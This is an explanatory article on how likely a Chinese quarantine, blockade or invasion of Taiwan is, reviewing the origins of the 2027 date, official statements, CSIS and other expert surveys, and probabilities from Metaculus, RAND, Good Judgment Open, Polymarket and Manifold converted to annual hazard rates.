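# How likely is a Chinese blockade or invasion of Taiwan? Expert and forecaster probabilities

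## What is being forecast, and where does the year 2027 come from?

Taiwan is a self-governing democracy of about 23 million people off China's southeastern coast. The People's Republic of China claims the island as its territory, and its leaders have never ruled out taking it by force. Taiwan's government rejects that claim and says only the island's people can decide their future. The United States has no formal diplomatic relations with Taiwan but is its main backer and arms supplier, and has traditionally not said how it would respond to an attack.

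The dispute matters for artificial intelligence because Taiwan's factories, above all those of the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), make most of the world's most advanced chips, including most of the processors that companies use to train and run large AI models. Comparable plants take years to build elsewhere. Taiwan's plants also depend on steady imports of fuel, chemicals and spare parts, so closing the shipping lanes could stop production even if no factory were hit. The U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) warned in its Annual Threat Assessment that a conflict could disrupt American access to semiconductor technology, and that the world economy would suffer even if US forces stayed out.

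People who estimate the risk of a Chinese "move" on Taiwan may mean different operations. In a quarantine, China's coast guard or another law-enforcement agency restricts trade into Taiwan, for instance by inspecting ships and turning some back, while the military stays in the background. In a blockade, China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), cut the island off by sea and air, with or without missile strikes. In an invasion, the PLA tries to land troops and take control of Taiwan's main island; seizing a small outlying island would not count.

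The chance of an invasion doesn't include cases in which China blockades Taiwan but doesn't invade. The chance of "a blockade or an invasion" is at least as high as the chance of either one, but usually lower than the two added together, because a blockade could be the first stage of an invasion.

### Ability, intention and probability

Statements about Taiwan also tend to conflate three claims: that China will be able to attack, that it plans to attack, and that an attack has a given probability by a given date. None of these implies the others. Armies can do many things that their governments never order, and militaries keep plans for wars they do not expect to fight. An attack is also possible without a current plan, since leaders can make one later or enter a war unintentionally. A probability estimate has to account for all of this and for what Taiwan and the United States do in the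 meantime.

Some of the figures that experts give are conditional probabilities, meaning the chance of one event given that something else is true. Suppose a forecaster sees a 5% chance that China's leaders decide, before the end of 2030, to force unification. Suppose she also thinks that, if they did so decide, there would be a 60% chance of an invasion before that date. (Both figures are invented for the example.) The 60% is the conditional probability. Assuming that no invasion happens without such a decision, the plain probability of an invasion by the end of 2030 is

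P(invasion) = P(decision) × P(invasion, given a decision) = 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.03,

or 3%. A headline writer could report either "60%" or "3%" and quote her correctly both times.

### How 2027 became the date

The year 2027 originally comes from a series of dated goals set by China's leaders, according to Defense News' *How DC became obsessed with a potential 2027 Chinese invasion of Taiwan* (2024). They want to achieve "national rejuvenation", which includes unification with Taiwan, by 2049, the centenary of the People's Republic. They want the modernisation of the armed forces to be "basically complete" by 2035. In 2020 they added a goal for 2027, the centenary of the PLA. The published goal for that year does not mention Taiwan. In the Pentagon's translation, it is to speed up the "mechanization, informatization, and intelligentization" of the forces, meaning better equipment, better use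 of data, and services that can fight together.

American officials supplied the link. Admiral Philip Davidson, then head of US Indo-Pacific Command, made the date famous with a remark to the Senate Armed Services Committee on 9 March 2021, at the end of a rather loose exchange. According to the committee's transcript, Senator Dan Sullivan listed a year of alarming Chinese conduct, from the border conflict with India to the suppression of dissent in Hong Kong, and asked how it affected Davidson's timeline for a conflict in the Taiwan Strait. Davidson pointed to the ships, aircraft and rockets China had fielded. He worried that its leaders were bringing forward their ambition to supplant the United States, and he counted Taiwan among their earlier aims. He concluded that the threat "is manifest during this decade, in fact, in the next six years."

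Six years from that hearing is March 2027, though Davidson did not name the year in his answer. He gave no probability, and he combined evidence of China's ability with a worry about its intentions. The period soon became known as the "Davidson window", and people have interpreted it differently. Axios' *Taiwan 2027* (2025) describes it as the period in which China wanted to secure a capability. The Taipei Times (2025) reported that Davidson recalled telling senators an invasion could happen within ten years or even six, and that he cautioned against treating that timeline as a definitive plan.

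General Mark Milley, then the most senior US officer, gave a narrower account at a later hearing. He said Davidson's remark was based on a speech in which Xi Jinping, China's leader, told the military to develop the ability to seize Taiwan and to move the target "from 2035 to 2027". US officials had not released the speech's text when Defense News traced the story three years later.

After 2027 became widely cited, some officers went further. In a memo that leaked in January 2023, General Mike Minihan, the head of the US Air Force's Air Mobility Command, wrote "My gut tells me we will fight" China in 2025, though he hoped he was wrong. The year ended without a war. Because Minihan gave no percentage, it is hard to say how badly he missed. If he had put the chance at one in five, the outcome would have counted little against him. Pentagon officials responded with a new line, that conflict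 was "neither imminent nor inevitable", and kept to it.

The lasting version of the claim about 2027 dates from February 2023, when William Burns, then director of the CIA, spoke at Georgetown University. Burns said the United States knew "as a matter of intelligence" that Xi had ordered the PLA to be ready to invade by 2027, but added that this did not mean Xi had "decided to conduct an invasion in 2027, or any other year" (Radio Free Asia, *CIA director*, 2023). In a television interview later that month, he said Xi and his commanders doubted that they could invade successfully (DW, *China has doubts on ability to invade Taiwan, CIA chief says*, 2023).

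When analysts refer to the 2027 readiness goal, they mean this reported order. It sets a target for ability, which the PLA may miss, and Burns expressly declined to infer an intention from it. According to a US official, Xi complained at a summit near San Francisco in November 2023 about American reports that he was planning military action in 2027 or 2035, and said there were "no such plans". This reported denial is compatible with Burns's account, because a leader can order his forces to be ready by a date without planning to use them then.

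The 2027 goal concerns an invasion. A blockade requires no landing, so the PLA could presumably attempt one before it was ready to invade, and the goal has little bearing on when a blockade might come.

The date stuck in Washington partly because it helped secure funding. A Republican congressional aide told Defense News that one could draw "a direct line" from Davidson's testimony to US financing for Taiwanese arms purchases. Analysts at the Stimson Center (2025), a Washington think tank, were more critical, arguing that many politicians and defence commentators treat an invasion as a foregone conclusion mainly because they need a threat to justify budgets. Budget motives may explain why the year became so prominent, but they have no bearing on whether Xi gave the order.

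### What officials have said since late 2025

The Pentagon restated the readiness goal in unusually blunt terms on 23 December 2025, in its annual report to Congress on China's military. In a passage reproduced by Small Wars Journal, it wrote that Chinese leaders expect to have forces that can "fight and win a war on Taiwan" by the end of 2027. To meet the goal, the PLA must be able to defeat Taiwan, offset American power in nuclear and other strategic weapons, and deter other countries in the region. According to the summary in Breaking Defense's *China military buildup leaves US increasingly vulnerable* (2025), the PLA was well on its way to being able to defeat Taiwan "if so ordered".

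Those three words limit the claim to ability. The claim is second-hand, because Pentagon officials were describing what Chinese leaders expect of their own forces, not giving an American judgement about who would win. The Edge Singapore noted that the officials also counted a maritime blockade among the options that the PLA is refining.

By this time Xi's anti-corruption campaign had removed many senior officers and heads of defence firms. According to the naval scholar Andrew Erickson (2025), Pentagon officials still thought the PLA was making steady progress toward the 2027 goals.

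In March 2026, the intelligence agencies judged that Chinese leaders "do not currently plan to execute an invasion of Taiwan in ..." and have no fixed timeline for unification. They expected Beijing to spend 2026 creating the conditions for eventual unification "short of conflict". They called the PLA's progress "steady but uneven", which was slightly less positive than the Pentagon's description three months earlier. They also believed that Chinese officials see an amphibious landing as extremely difficult, with a serious risk of failure, especially if the United States intervened. The agencies expressed likelihood in words such as "probably".

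The agencies may have misjudged Chinese plans. Outsiders can count ships by satellite, but it is much harder to learn what a handful of leaders in Beijing have decided among themselves. The word "currently" also limits the judgement to what the agencies knew in mid-March, and Milley had warned Congress years before that intent "can change quickly". Chinese law sets no date for using force, but it does set conditions, mainly an attempt by Taiwan to declare independence. Such an attempt in 2027 could lead to war even if Chinese leaders had no plan for one that year.

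Another complaint is that the agencies' public passage on China and Taiwan discussed invasion but never mentioned a blockade, although the Pentagon had just listed one among the PLA's options. Reading "no plan to invade" as "no plan to attack" goes beyond what the agencies wrote.

The agencies' claim is modest. They denied only that Beijing plans to invade in one particular year, and wrote in the same passage that the PLA is still preparing to take Taiwan by force if its leaders so direct. Public evidence also supports their judgement. Six months earlier, Stimson Center analysts had used it to argue that an invasion would risk nuclear escalation and be a dangerous gamble for the Communist Party at home. The agencies' finding that Beijing has no fixed timeline applies to unification by any means, including a blockade. Their expectation that Beijing will stay "short of conflict" in 2026 also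 implicitly excludes a military blockade, which would hardly fit that description. A coast-guard quarantine could fit it, and the agencies give no guidance on one in the public text. Because they also brief policymakers in classified settings, this omission is weak evidence of what they privately think.

Reuters reported on 1 October 2026 that US officials considered a Chinese invasion of Taiwan before 2028 increasingly unlikely. The Straits Times carried the story as *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan as unlikely before 2028* (2026). It cited four anonymous sources: two current officials, one former official and one other person familiar with the matter. The Pentagon declined to comment.

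They gave two main reasons. The first was the purges, which they gave more weight than the Pentagon had in December. Investigations and expulsions have reduced the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA, from seven members to two active ones, including Xi. The sources thought the PLA had probably achieved less in 2025 than it intended. The second reason was Taiwan's 2028 election, which some Chinese officials hope will bring in a friendlier government.

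The same people saw more danger from 2028 onward if the Democratic Progressive Party, which champions Taiwan's separate identity, wins a fourth consecutive term, particularly if President Lai Ching-te is re-elected. Beijing may then look increasingly to force, and one official said that 2028 "becomes pretty sporty" in that case. They disagreed about the effect of the 2028 US presidential election. Three of them thought Beijing might wait for the result, while one official doubted that it would be decisive, since Chinese leaders see both US parties as largely aligned on Taiwan. President Trump gave a simpler reason for calm in 2025, when he said Xi had told him China would not invade while he was in office. That is a second-hand report of an intention, and it covers only the period until Trump's term ends in January 2029.

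Of these statements, the one in The Straits Times story comes closest to a probability by a date, though "increasingly unlikely" could mean 10% or 1%. If the officials are right, the risk is not spread evenly over the years, so one forecaster could give a low probability for the end of 2027 and another a much higher one for 2030 without disagreeing.

Military commanders have continued to use 2027 as a deadline for their own readiness. General Ronald Clark, who commands US Army Pacific, told a conference in Honolulu on 27 October 2026 that the Davidson window was "still valid". He compared the date to a chalk line that his command had snapped "to say we need to be ready by this date", according to a Stars and Stripes report republished by The American Legion as *U.S. Army Pacific plans for possibility of war over Taiwan next year* (2026). The Army has been rotating troops and equipment through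 the island chains nearest China on the assumption that the PLA will be able to seize Taiwan in 2027 and may intend to.

Such an assumption is prudent for a commander even if he thinks war improbable, because being unready for a war would be far worse than preparing for one that never comes, but it is not evidence that war is coming. According to ChinaTechNews' *Could China Invade Taiwan In 2027?* (2026), which drew on an Axios report of 3 November, Clark described 2027 as a deadline for preparedness, not a forecast, and planned to continue the same work after it. Clark was Davidson's chief of staff in 2021 and helped prepare the testimony that started the discussion.

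Davidson discussed that testimony in a November 2026 podcast and said, "I'm hoping to be wrong," according to Altman (2026), *‘Davidson Window’ Admiral Hopes He Was Wrong On China’s Ability*. If he was wrong, he said, the measures his command recommended have worked, and he mentioned new missile deployments in the Philippines and Japan's doubling of its defence spending to 2% of GDP. That could be true, but it makes the warning very hard to test, because even the absence of a war by 2027 would count as evidence that people had heeded it. The purges could instead explain a peaceful 2027, without American policy having played any part.

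The most recent official statement is from Admiral Samuel Paparo, who now holds Davidson's old command. He told a defence forum in California on 5 December 2026 that he had always avoided treating 2027 as a "go by date" (Altman 2026, *China's Confidence It Can Take Taiwan Is Growing*). In his view, the PLA has long kept itself ready for a "war of necessity", and its goal is to be ready for a "war of choice". On that account, China will not become ready on a particular day, and the thing to watch is its leaders' confidence. He thinks their confidence is rising, and cited more than 30 naval combatants, 200 fighter aircraft and 800 ballistic missiles added in 18 months.

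Paparo's account does not fit easily with the October story. He said this year's Chinese training was the largest ever seen and last year's had been the largest until then. An official who spoke to Reuters said the 2025 exercises were smaller and less threatening than those of the past several years, and thought Chinese officers were dissatisfied with their own readiness. The two may be counting different exercises, or giving weight to different things, since purges damage command and planning, which a count of ships and missiles does not capture. Neither gave a probability of an attack, nor did Davidson, Burns, Clark, the Pentagon or the intelligence agencies.

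## What do surveyed experts say, and are their answers probabilities?

Several think tanks have polled experts outside government, who are freer to speculate than officials. Journalists often quote the resulting percentages as if they were probabilities. The best-known surveys are by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, which polled specialists on China and Taiwan in 2022, 2023 and 2025.

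### The 2022 survey and the word "possible"

CSIS polled 64 experts between 10 August and 8 September 2022, just after China held unprecedented military exercises in response to a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives. They were 28 former senior US officials, 23 former government analysts and 13 academics and think-tank researchers. Asked how likely an amphibious invasion was in the next ten years, 63% answered "possible", 27% "unlikely" and 8% "likely". The breakdown by type of respondent implies that one other respondent chose "very likely". None of the former senior officials chose a rating above "possible".

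The experts were more worried about force short of an invasion. Over the same ten years, 30% thought it likely and 22% very likely that China would deliberately escalate to such force. CSIS gave a blockade as an example, but seizing a small outlying island would presumably count too, so the combined 52% does not measure how many expected a blockade.

The 8% is the share of experts who called an invasion likely, not the probability of an invasion. If all 64 experts had privately put the chance at 30%, probably none would have called an invasion likely, and the share would have been zero. If they had all put it at 70%, the share would have been close to 100%.

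Most of the respondents also chose "possible", the least informative word on the list, which could describe a 1% chance or a 50% chance. Von Sydow (2024) made the same complaint about "likely" in *Is a conflict over Taiwan drawing near?*, a review of Taiwan forecasts for the Swedish Institute of International Affairs, but still thought the answers were a useful general indication of expert opinion.

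One can turn the 2022 answers into a single number by assigning a probability to each word and taking the average. The table shows two illustrative averages, both based on invented probabilities. The three published shares add up to 98%, and the table counts the remaining 2% of answers as "very likely".

| Answer | Share of experts | Lower reading | Higher reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikely | 27% | 3% | 10% |
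| Possible | 63% | 10% | 30% |
| Likely | 8% | 60% | 70% |
| Very likely | 2% | 85% | 90% |
| **Average chance of invasion in ten years** | | **about 14%** | **about 29%** |

The lower figure is 0.27 × 3 + 0.63 × 10 + 0.08 × 60 + 0.02 × 85 = 13.6. Both readings seem defensible, though the higher figure is about twice the lower. Almost 13 of the 15 points between them come from the value given to "possible". In the lower reading, the five or six people who answered "likely" or "very likely" supply nearly half of the total, so the result also depends heavily on what they meant.

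### The 2023 survey and its conditions

In the 2022 survey, more than three-quarters of the experts said China would invade within six months if Taiwan declared independence, although only about a tenth thought an invasion was likely within ten years. The two answers are consistent because few people expect Taiwan to declare independence.

Conditions matter even more in the next survey, which CSIS ran with the Institute for National Defense and Security Research (INDSR), a Taiwanese think tank. *Surveying the Experts* (Lin, Hart and colleagues, 2024) collected answers from 52 US and 35 Taiwanese experts between 28 November and 15 December 2023. It defined quarantine, blockade and invasion for the respondents and dropped "possible" from the scale, which had four answers from "very unlikely" to "very likely".

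Their most quoted result is that about 80% of both the US and the Taiwanese experts rated a "highly kinetic" blockade, one with strikes on the island itself, as likely or very likely in the next five years. The experts were asked what Beijing would do if its main goal were "to immediately force Taiwan's unification". On the same assumption, 67% of the US experts and 77% of the Taiwanese experts rated an invasion as likely or very likely.

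Lin and colleagues also asked the same experts about the same operations over the same five years, but supposing that Beijing's goal was to punish Taiwan and change its policies without forcing unification at once. In that case, about 10% of US experts thought a highly kinetic blockade was likely, and 6% thought an invasion was. Among Taiwanese experts, the shares were roughly a third and a seventh.

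The 80% is the share of experts who picked one of the top two answers, not a conditional probability like the 60% in the earlier example. Turning it into a forecast would also require knowing how likely Beijing is to adopt either goal, which the survey did not cover.

In the published summary, only 13% of US and 6% of Taiwanese experts thought the 2027 readiness goal would affect Beijing's choice between a quarantine, a blockade and an invasion. The summary omits another condition from the questionnaire, that respondents had to assume Beijing already believed Taiwan had "crossed a major red line towards independence". The finding is therefore about how China would react to a provocation, and gives little evidence about whether 2027 matters without one.

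Press accounts were less accurate. Radio Free Asia (RFA) covered the survey under the headline *China unlikely to invade Taiwan in next 5 years*, but no one had asked the experts that question without attaching a condition. The headline seems to rest mainly on a question about whether China "currently" had the ability to invade effectively. Among US experts 27% agreed that it did, as did 17% of Taiwanese experts. RFA reported this as a judgement about China's ability "within the next five years". It kept the condition on the blockade result, but wrote that 80% of respondents thought a blockade was the most likely scenario. The experts had rated each scenario separately, and many rated several as likely.

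CSIS contributed to some of this confusion. Its own summary put the conditional results under a heading that called a quarantine or blockade more likely than an invasion in the next five years, without stating the condition. Its surveys also aren't independent of one another. In 2023, 47 US experts let CSIS print their names, and 31 of them also appear on the 2022 list, so agreement between the two surveys partly reflects the same people holding the same views.

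### Did the predicted crisis of 2024 happen?

The experts in the 2023 survey answered one unconditional question about the future, which was how likely a crisis in the Taiwan Strait was in 2024. In the US group, 67% called one likely or very likely, as did 57% of the Taiwanese group. Lin and colleagues defined a crisis as a situation similar to that of 1995–96, with a significant rise in tension, at least one major PLA exercise aimed at coercing Taiwan, and renewed Chinese threats to use force.

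The PLA held two named exercises around the island that year: Joint Sword-2024A in May, three days after President Lai's inauguration, and Joint Sword-2024B in October. It presented the first as punishment for separatism. The exercises arguably meet the definition's minimum conditions, but they are harder to compare with 1995–96, when China fired missiles into waters near Taiwan's ports and the United States sent two aircraft carrier groups. A fair judge could decide either way on whether they qualify.

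If the lower threshold for a "crisis" is the right one, the prediction was easy to get right. CSIS later counted roughly two or three large named PLA exercises around Taiwan every year, so a forecaster who predicted a crisis each December would usually be right.

A related question is a better test because its condition was met. The experts predicted the most escalatory step Beijing would take in 2024 if it disliked the result of Taiwan's January election, which it clearly did. About 60% of the US experts correctly chose large exercises with temporary blockade-like effects. Nearly half of the Taiwanese experts expected nothing beyond diplomatic and economic pressure. Few in either group expected a quarantine or anything worse. This counts modestly in favour of the US panel, though its answer was not a bold prediction after the exercises of August 2022 and April 2023.

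### The 2025 survey and the direction of risk

The third CSIS survey ran from 1 to 18 December 2025 and drew 79 former US officials and China experts. *Surveying the Experts* (Lin, Hart and colleagues, 2026) reports that 41% saw a higher risk of a US-China military conflict over Taiwan in the next three years than they had a year earlier. Another 24% saw a lower risk, and 35% saw no change.

These answers show whether experts think the risk is rising or falling, but not how high they think it is. An expert who moved from 1% to 2% and one who moved from 20% to 40% would both have answered "higher". The report concludes that experts "see the risk of a war over Taiwan rising". More respondents saw it rising than falling, but 59% saw no increase. The question was also about a war between China and the United States, so it did not cover a blockade that the United States chose not to resist.

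Thirteen percent thought Xi's purges of the armed forces had damaged readiness enough to prevent China from using significant force in the next two years, while about 57% thought the purges had a major impact but would not prevent it. The second group said only that the purges did not rule out an attack, not that they expected one. The experts answered a month before the Communist Party announced an investigation of Zhang Youxia, China's highest-ranking general, so some might answer differently now.

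### Surveys that came closer to a number

A few surveys outside the CSIS series asked for the odds that China would use force within a set period, or simply whether it would. The closest to a true probability comes from a 2023 poll of international relations scholars by the Teaching, Research and International Policy (TRIP) project. According to von Sydow, the median respondent put the probability that China would use force against Taiwan in the next year at 10–19%. In the same poll, 22 of 363 respondents (6%) thought that China would do so. The median probability was thus two or three times the share of respondents who expected China to use force.

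The scholars' median looks high, because a 10% chance every year would add up to about 65% over a decade. However, "use force" covers far more than an invasion. China did not attack in the year they were asked about, which is consistent with a forecast of 10–19% but slightly favors a lower one, such as 1%.

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a New York think tank, gives rough numerical meanings to the likelihood ratings in its annual conflict survey. In November 2025 it sent the survey to about 15,000 officials, academics and other experts, and about 620 replied. Stares (2025), in *Preventive Priorities Survey 2026*, reports that they rated a severe crisis in the Taiwan Strait in 2026 as of "moderate" likelihood, which the survey defines as an even chance. In the survey's description, Chinese pressure sets off the crisis, which draws in the United States and other countries in the region.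 The crisis need not involve a blockade or an invasion.

That scale is too coarse to take literally. "Low" means improbable or highly unlikely and "moderate" means an even chance, so an expert who believed in a 30% chance had no suitable answer. Respondents put 28 of the 30 scenarios at "moderate" or "high", and CFR then described all 28 as having at least a 50% chance. A Taiwan crisis also received a "moderate" rating for 2023, according to the Taipei Times, and again for 2025. If each year had an independent 50% chance of a severe crisis, there was a 25% chance that neither year would have one. Neither obviously did, which is only weak evidence against the ratings.

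The most alarming figures come from the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank. For *Welcome to 2036*, Aylward, Engelke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 447 strategists and forecasting practitioners from 72 countries in November and December 2025. Seventy percent agreed that China will try to take Taiwan by force within ten years, including 21% who agreed strongly. The report presents this as a rise from 50% two years earlier and 65% one year earlier. It leaves out the first survey in the series, *Welcome to 2033*, in which 70% also agreed, though only 12% strongly. Over the four surveys, the share fell by 20 points and then recovered, so the rise looks less like a steady trend.

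The results of this series differ sharply from those of the 2022 CSIS survey, in which about 10% of the panel called an invasion likely, though both used a ten-year horizon. Some of the difference must come from wording. Taking Taiwan "by force" might include a blockade, people tend to agree with survey statements, and anyone who thinks the chance is 55% can honestly agree that it will happen. The rest probably comes from who answered, since the Atlantic Council's respondents are mostly generalists. The CSIS specialists' view seems to deserve more weight on a question about Chinese decisions.

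Another panel of specialists gave answers closer to those of CSIS. Defense Priorities, a think tank that favours a restrained US foreign policy, emailed 162 US-based experts in early 2025, and 51 replied. The first question in its *Expert Survey* was how likely China is to invade Taiwan in the next five years. The question set no condition, and the answers did not include "possible". *Will the U.S. go to war over Taiwan?* (Kavanagh, 2025) reports that about 85% chose one of the two "unlikely" options and nobody chose "very likely". The sample may lean towards low estimates if experts who share the think tank's outlook were more likely to reply, and those who chose "somewhat unlikely" could still have meant a 40% chance.

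Surveys in Taiwan and China don't provide a probability of attack either. In a September 2024 INDSR poll of about 1,200 people in Taiwan, 61% thought an attack within five years was unlikely or very unlikely (Taipei Times, 2024). CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, surveyed dozens of Chinese experts and ranked the Taiwan Strait first among China's external security risks for 2026. An improbable risk can still rank first if it would be damaging enough.

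### Analysts who name a period

Individual analysts sometimes make firmer predictions than panels do, and Von Sydow lists several examples. Robert O'Brien, a former US national security adviser, warned in 2021 that an invasion could come within two years, and in 2023 he said it could come within another two. No invasion occurred in either period. In 2022 the scholar Oriana Skylar Mastro, who also took part in the first two CSIS surveys, predicted a "100% chance of some sort of use of force" within five years, that is, by 2027. In 2023 Matt Pottinger, O'Brien's former deputy, put the chance of an invasion within ten years at more than 50%.

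In *Xi Jinping's Taiwan Dashboard*, written for the US Air Force's Air University early in President Trump's second term, Moore argues at greater length that an invasion is likely within one to three years, a period that ends around 2028. He lists 13 indicators that Xi might watch. He thinks waiting helps China on two of them, because the PLA gets stronger and a weak economy has time to recover, but hurts it on the other 11. For example, fewer people in Taiwan identify as Chinese each year, American support is growing, and TSMC's factories abroad are making its plants in Taiwan less valuable to capture.

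The tally of 11 to two overstates the difference, because the 11 include perhaps seven separate reasons. Two concern semiconductors, two hypersonic missiles, two American commitment to Taiwan, and two hostility between Washington and Beijing. Moore concedes that demographic decline may not matter much for some years. Bonnie Glaser, a long-standing Taiwan specialist, argued in an October 2026 interview for the Hoover Institution's *Taiwan* (2026) that interest in the chipmaker TSMC does not drive Beijing's decisions.

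A more serious problem is that the indicators are mostly evidence of when Xi would attack if he intended to, and much weaker evidence that he intends to. Counting them also gives each the same weight, though a single one could be decisive. Moore accepts that most observers think the PLA is not ready for a full invasion, and that could outweigh everything else for a leader who fears a failed landing.

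The opposing case is that events have postponed an attack. *Where There Is No Will, There Is No Way* (2026), from the Estonian defence think tank ICDS, predicts no attack in 2027 or 2028, and perhaps none in 2029. Its first reason is that, with Zhang Youxia gone, the two remaining members of the Central Military Commission have 15 departments and five theatre commands to supervise, and new appointees will need years to settle in. Its second is that Xi has a reason to wait if he thinks Cheng Li-wun, who leads Taiwan's opposition party, the Kuomintang, and favours closer ties with the mainland, could win the presidency in 2028. US officials gave broadly similar reasons in October 2026, according to The Straits Times.

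ICDS acknowledges the weak points in its argument. Cheng may not win, or even become the candidate. China went to war in Korea in 1950 and against India in 1962 when it was badly placed to fight, because Mao thought he had no choice. Zhang may even have been purged because he resisted the 2027 target, in which case the purge removed a source of restraint.

Much of the dispute is therefore about how ready the PLA is and whether Xi would wait until it is ready. Dennis Blair, a retired admiral who once led US forces in the Pacific, has argued that China cannot conquer Taiwan and won't be able to any time soon, chiefly because it lacks landing ships. Shugart (2026), in *The Risks of Downplaying China's Military*, replies that the PLA has spent years adapting civilian ferries to launch amphibious vehicles and building transfer bridges to unload ships without a port. He argues that nobody can be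 confident an invasion would fail, though he does not claim it would succeed.

For the period up to Taiwan's 2028 election, the argument that Xi will postpone a move against Taiwan seems stronger, because it rests on recent events that would plausibly change his calculations. It is less convincing for a blockade. In the 2023 survey, 80% of US experts agreed that China could already carry out a blockade, compared with 27% for an invasion. ICDS argues that the PLA's joint training isn't good enough for a blockade either, but disarray in the high command would probably delay a landing more than a blockade.

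## What numbers do forecasters and betting markets give, and how good are they?

Forecasting platforms and betting markets give the probability of a defined event by a set date, which most of the expert surveys did not. Their figures for Taiwan still range from 0.4% to 70%, partly because the deadlines are anywhere from six weeks to ten years away.

### The forecasts

Metaculus is a website where anyone can submit probabilities and build a reputation for accuracy. Its best-known question on the subject is *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?*, written by a user called casens (2022). In January 2025, forecasters put the chance of an invasion at 25% before 2030 and 34% before 2035. By November 2025, 886 people had taken part, and the crowd gave 10% for an invasion before 2028 and 0.4% for one before 2026. Each forecast is labelled only with a year, which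 must mean the start of that year, because the line labelled "2025" had already closed by January 2025. The 0.4% labelled "2026" therefore covered about six weeks, not the whole of 2026.

Far fewer people have forecast a blockade. As of November 2025, 90 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will China engage in a full-scale blockade against Taiwan* (2023) gave a 40% chance of one before 2030 and a 70% chance before 2035.

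The RAND Forecasting Initiative was a crowd-forecasting programme run by RAND, an American research organisation that does much of its work for the US government. Several thousand analysts, subject experts and members of the public took part. On the question *Will the People's Liberation Army invade, blockade, or attack the main island*, the crowd gave a 1% chance for the six months from 25 November 2025. RAND has since closed the programme, so there is no later figure.

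The company Good Judgment sells forecasts by a professional panel of superforecasters, people chosen for their unusually accurate records. It also runs Good Judgment Open, a separate free forecasting site that anyone can join. The panel contributed forecasts to The Economist's guide to 2026, but Taiwan is not among the subjects Good Judgment lists for that contribution.

The public site, Good Judgment Open, has several Taiwan questions, mostly about lesser incidents. In January 2026, its forecasters gave a 16% chance that a clash between Chinese and Taiwanese forces would kill at least two of their members before October (*Will there be a lethal confrontation between the national military forces*, 2025). In March, they gave a 23% chance that Taiwan would publicly accuse China before 2027 of landing military personnel on the Pratas Islands, a remote Taiwanese outpost in the South China Sea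 (*Before 1 January 2027, will Taiwan publicly accuse the People's Republic*, 2026).

In an older forecast, six anonymous superforecasters gave a median probability of 14% that a conflict between China and Taiwan would kill at least 100 people before 2026. Their individual answers ran from 8% to 23%. Chivers (2021), who had seen their work, reported the forecast in UnHerd. The 14% now circulates as "the superforecasters' estimate", but the article named no organisation behind them, so there is no basis for attributing it to Good Judgment.

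On Polymarket, people bet with cryptocurrency on contracts that pay a dollar if an event happens, so a price of 13 cents implies a chance of roughly 13%. Orrery's *Will China invade Taiwan by December 31, 2027?*, which tracks the market for an invasion by the end of 2027, showed that price on 29 July 2026, with $2.3 million traded. The market for the end of 2026 was much larger, with 33,872 traders and $25 million in bets, according to Struct's *Will China invade Taiwan by end of 2026?*. A third market gave a 2% chance in late April of an invasion by 30 June 2026, according to Improve the News' *Will There be a Military Crisis in the Taiwan Strait in 2026?*.

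Manifold works in a similar way but uses play money. In May 2026, its market *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan before 2030?* stood at 32%, with 938 traders. Another, *Will China invade Taiwan before 2027*, stood at 7%, but only 24 people had traded on it.

All these figures predate October 2026, when US officials told Reuters that an invasion before 2028 looked increasingly unlikely. Polymarket's odds may therefore be below 13% now.

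### What would count as a Yes?

The rules differ enough that a failed landing could count on one site and not on another. The 2024 round of the RAND Forecasting Initiative's question defined an invasion as an attempt by the PLA to land on, occupy or capture the main island, and a blockade as the use of ships or planes to stop people and goods from entering or leaving Taiwan. Neither had to succeed. Any PLA weapon that hit a target on the main island also counted, but a cyberattack did not. These rules cover almost every serious attack on the main island, but leave out the seizure of a smaller island and, presumably, a quarantine.

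Metaculus seems to define an invasion more strictly. A commenter on Manifold quoted the criterion from a closely related Metaculus question, which requires China to have deployed at least 1,000 PLA personnel to Taiwan to put the main island under its rule. A fleet that turned back or sank before landing that many might not qualify. Manifold's 2030 market resolves the same way Metaculus does, so its 32% is a forecast of the same event.

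Polymarket's rules are looser, requiring a military offensive "intended to establish control over any portion" of Taiwan, including inhabited outlying islands. Kinmen, which Taiwan governs, lies a few kilometres from the Chinese coast and would be far easier to take than Taiwan's main island. A blockade meant to force Taiwan's surrender might also qualify. If the evidence is ambiguous, holders of a cryptocurrency token called UMA decide the outcome, which adds a small risk that the payout won't match a plain reading of events.

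The title of the Metaculus blockade question leaves unclear whether a blockade that accompanies an invasion would count. With a 40% chance of a blockade and a 25% chance of an invasion before 2030, the chance of at least one is 40% if every invasion includes a blockade that counts, and 65% if the two never overlap. The lower end is more plausible because an invading force would almost certainly try to close Taiwan's ports. This estimate is still rough, since the invasion figure is ten months older than the blockade figure.

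### Putting the forecasts on one scale

A 10% chance by one date and a 34% chance by a later one can reflect the same view of the danger. To compare them, one can calculate the annual hazard rate, the constant yearly risk that would produce each forecast. If that risk is h, the chance of T years without the event is e^(−hT). The same chance equals 1 − P, where P is the forecast probability, so

h = −ln(1 − P)/T.

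A 25% chance over five years gives an annual rate h of 0.288/5, or about 5.8%. A 34% chance over ten years gives about 4.2%. RAND's 1% over half a year gives 2%, but the platform displayed whole percentages, so the crowd's actual forecast could have been anywhere from 0.5% to 1.5%, which is 1% to 3% a year.

| Source | Date | Event and deadline | People | Probability | Annual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
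| Chivers | July 2021 | Conflict with 100 deaths, before 2026 | 6 | 14% | 3.4% |
| Metaculus | Jan 2025 | Invasion, before 2030 | – | 25% | 5.8% |
| Metaculus | Jan 2025 | Invasion, before 2035 | – | 34% | 4.2% |
| Metaculus | Nov 2025 | Invasion, before 2026 | 886 | 0.4% | 3% |
| Metaculus | Nov 2025 | Invasion, before 2028 | 886 | 10% | 5% |
| Metaculus | Nov 2025 | Blockade, before 2030 | 90 | 40% | 12% |
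| Metaculus | Nov 2025 | Blockade, before 2035 | 90 | 70% | 13% |
| RAND Forecasting Initiative | Nov 2025 | Invasion, blockade or attack, within six months | – | 1% | 2% |
| Good Judgment Open | Jan 2026 | Clash with two deaths, before Oct 2026 | – | 16% | 25% |
| Improve the News, on Polymarket | Apr 2026 | Invasion, by 30 June 2026 | – | 2% | 12% |
| Manifold | May 2026 | Invasion, before 2030 | 938 | 32% | 11% |
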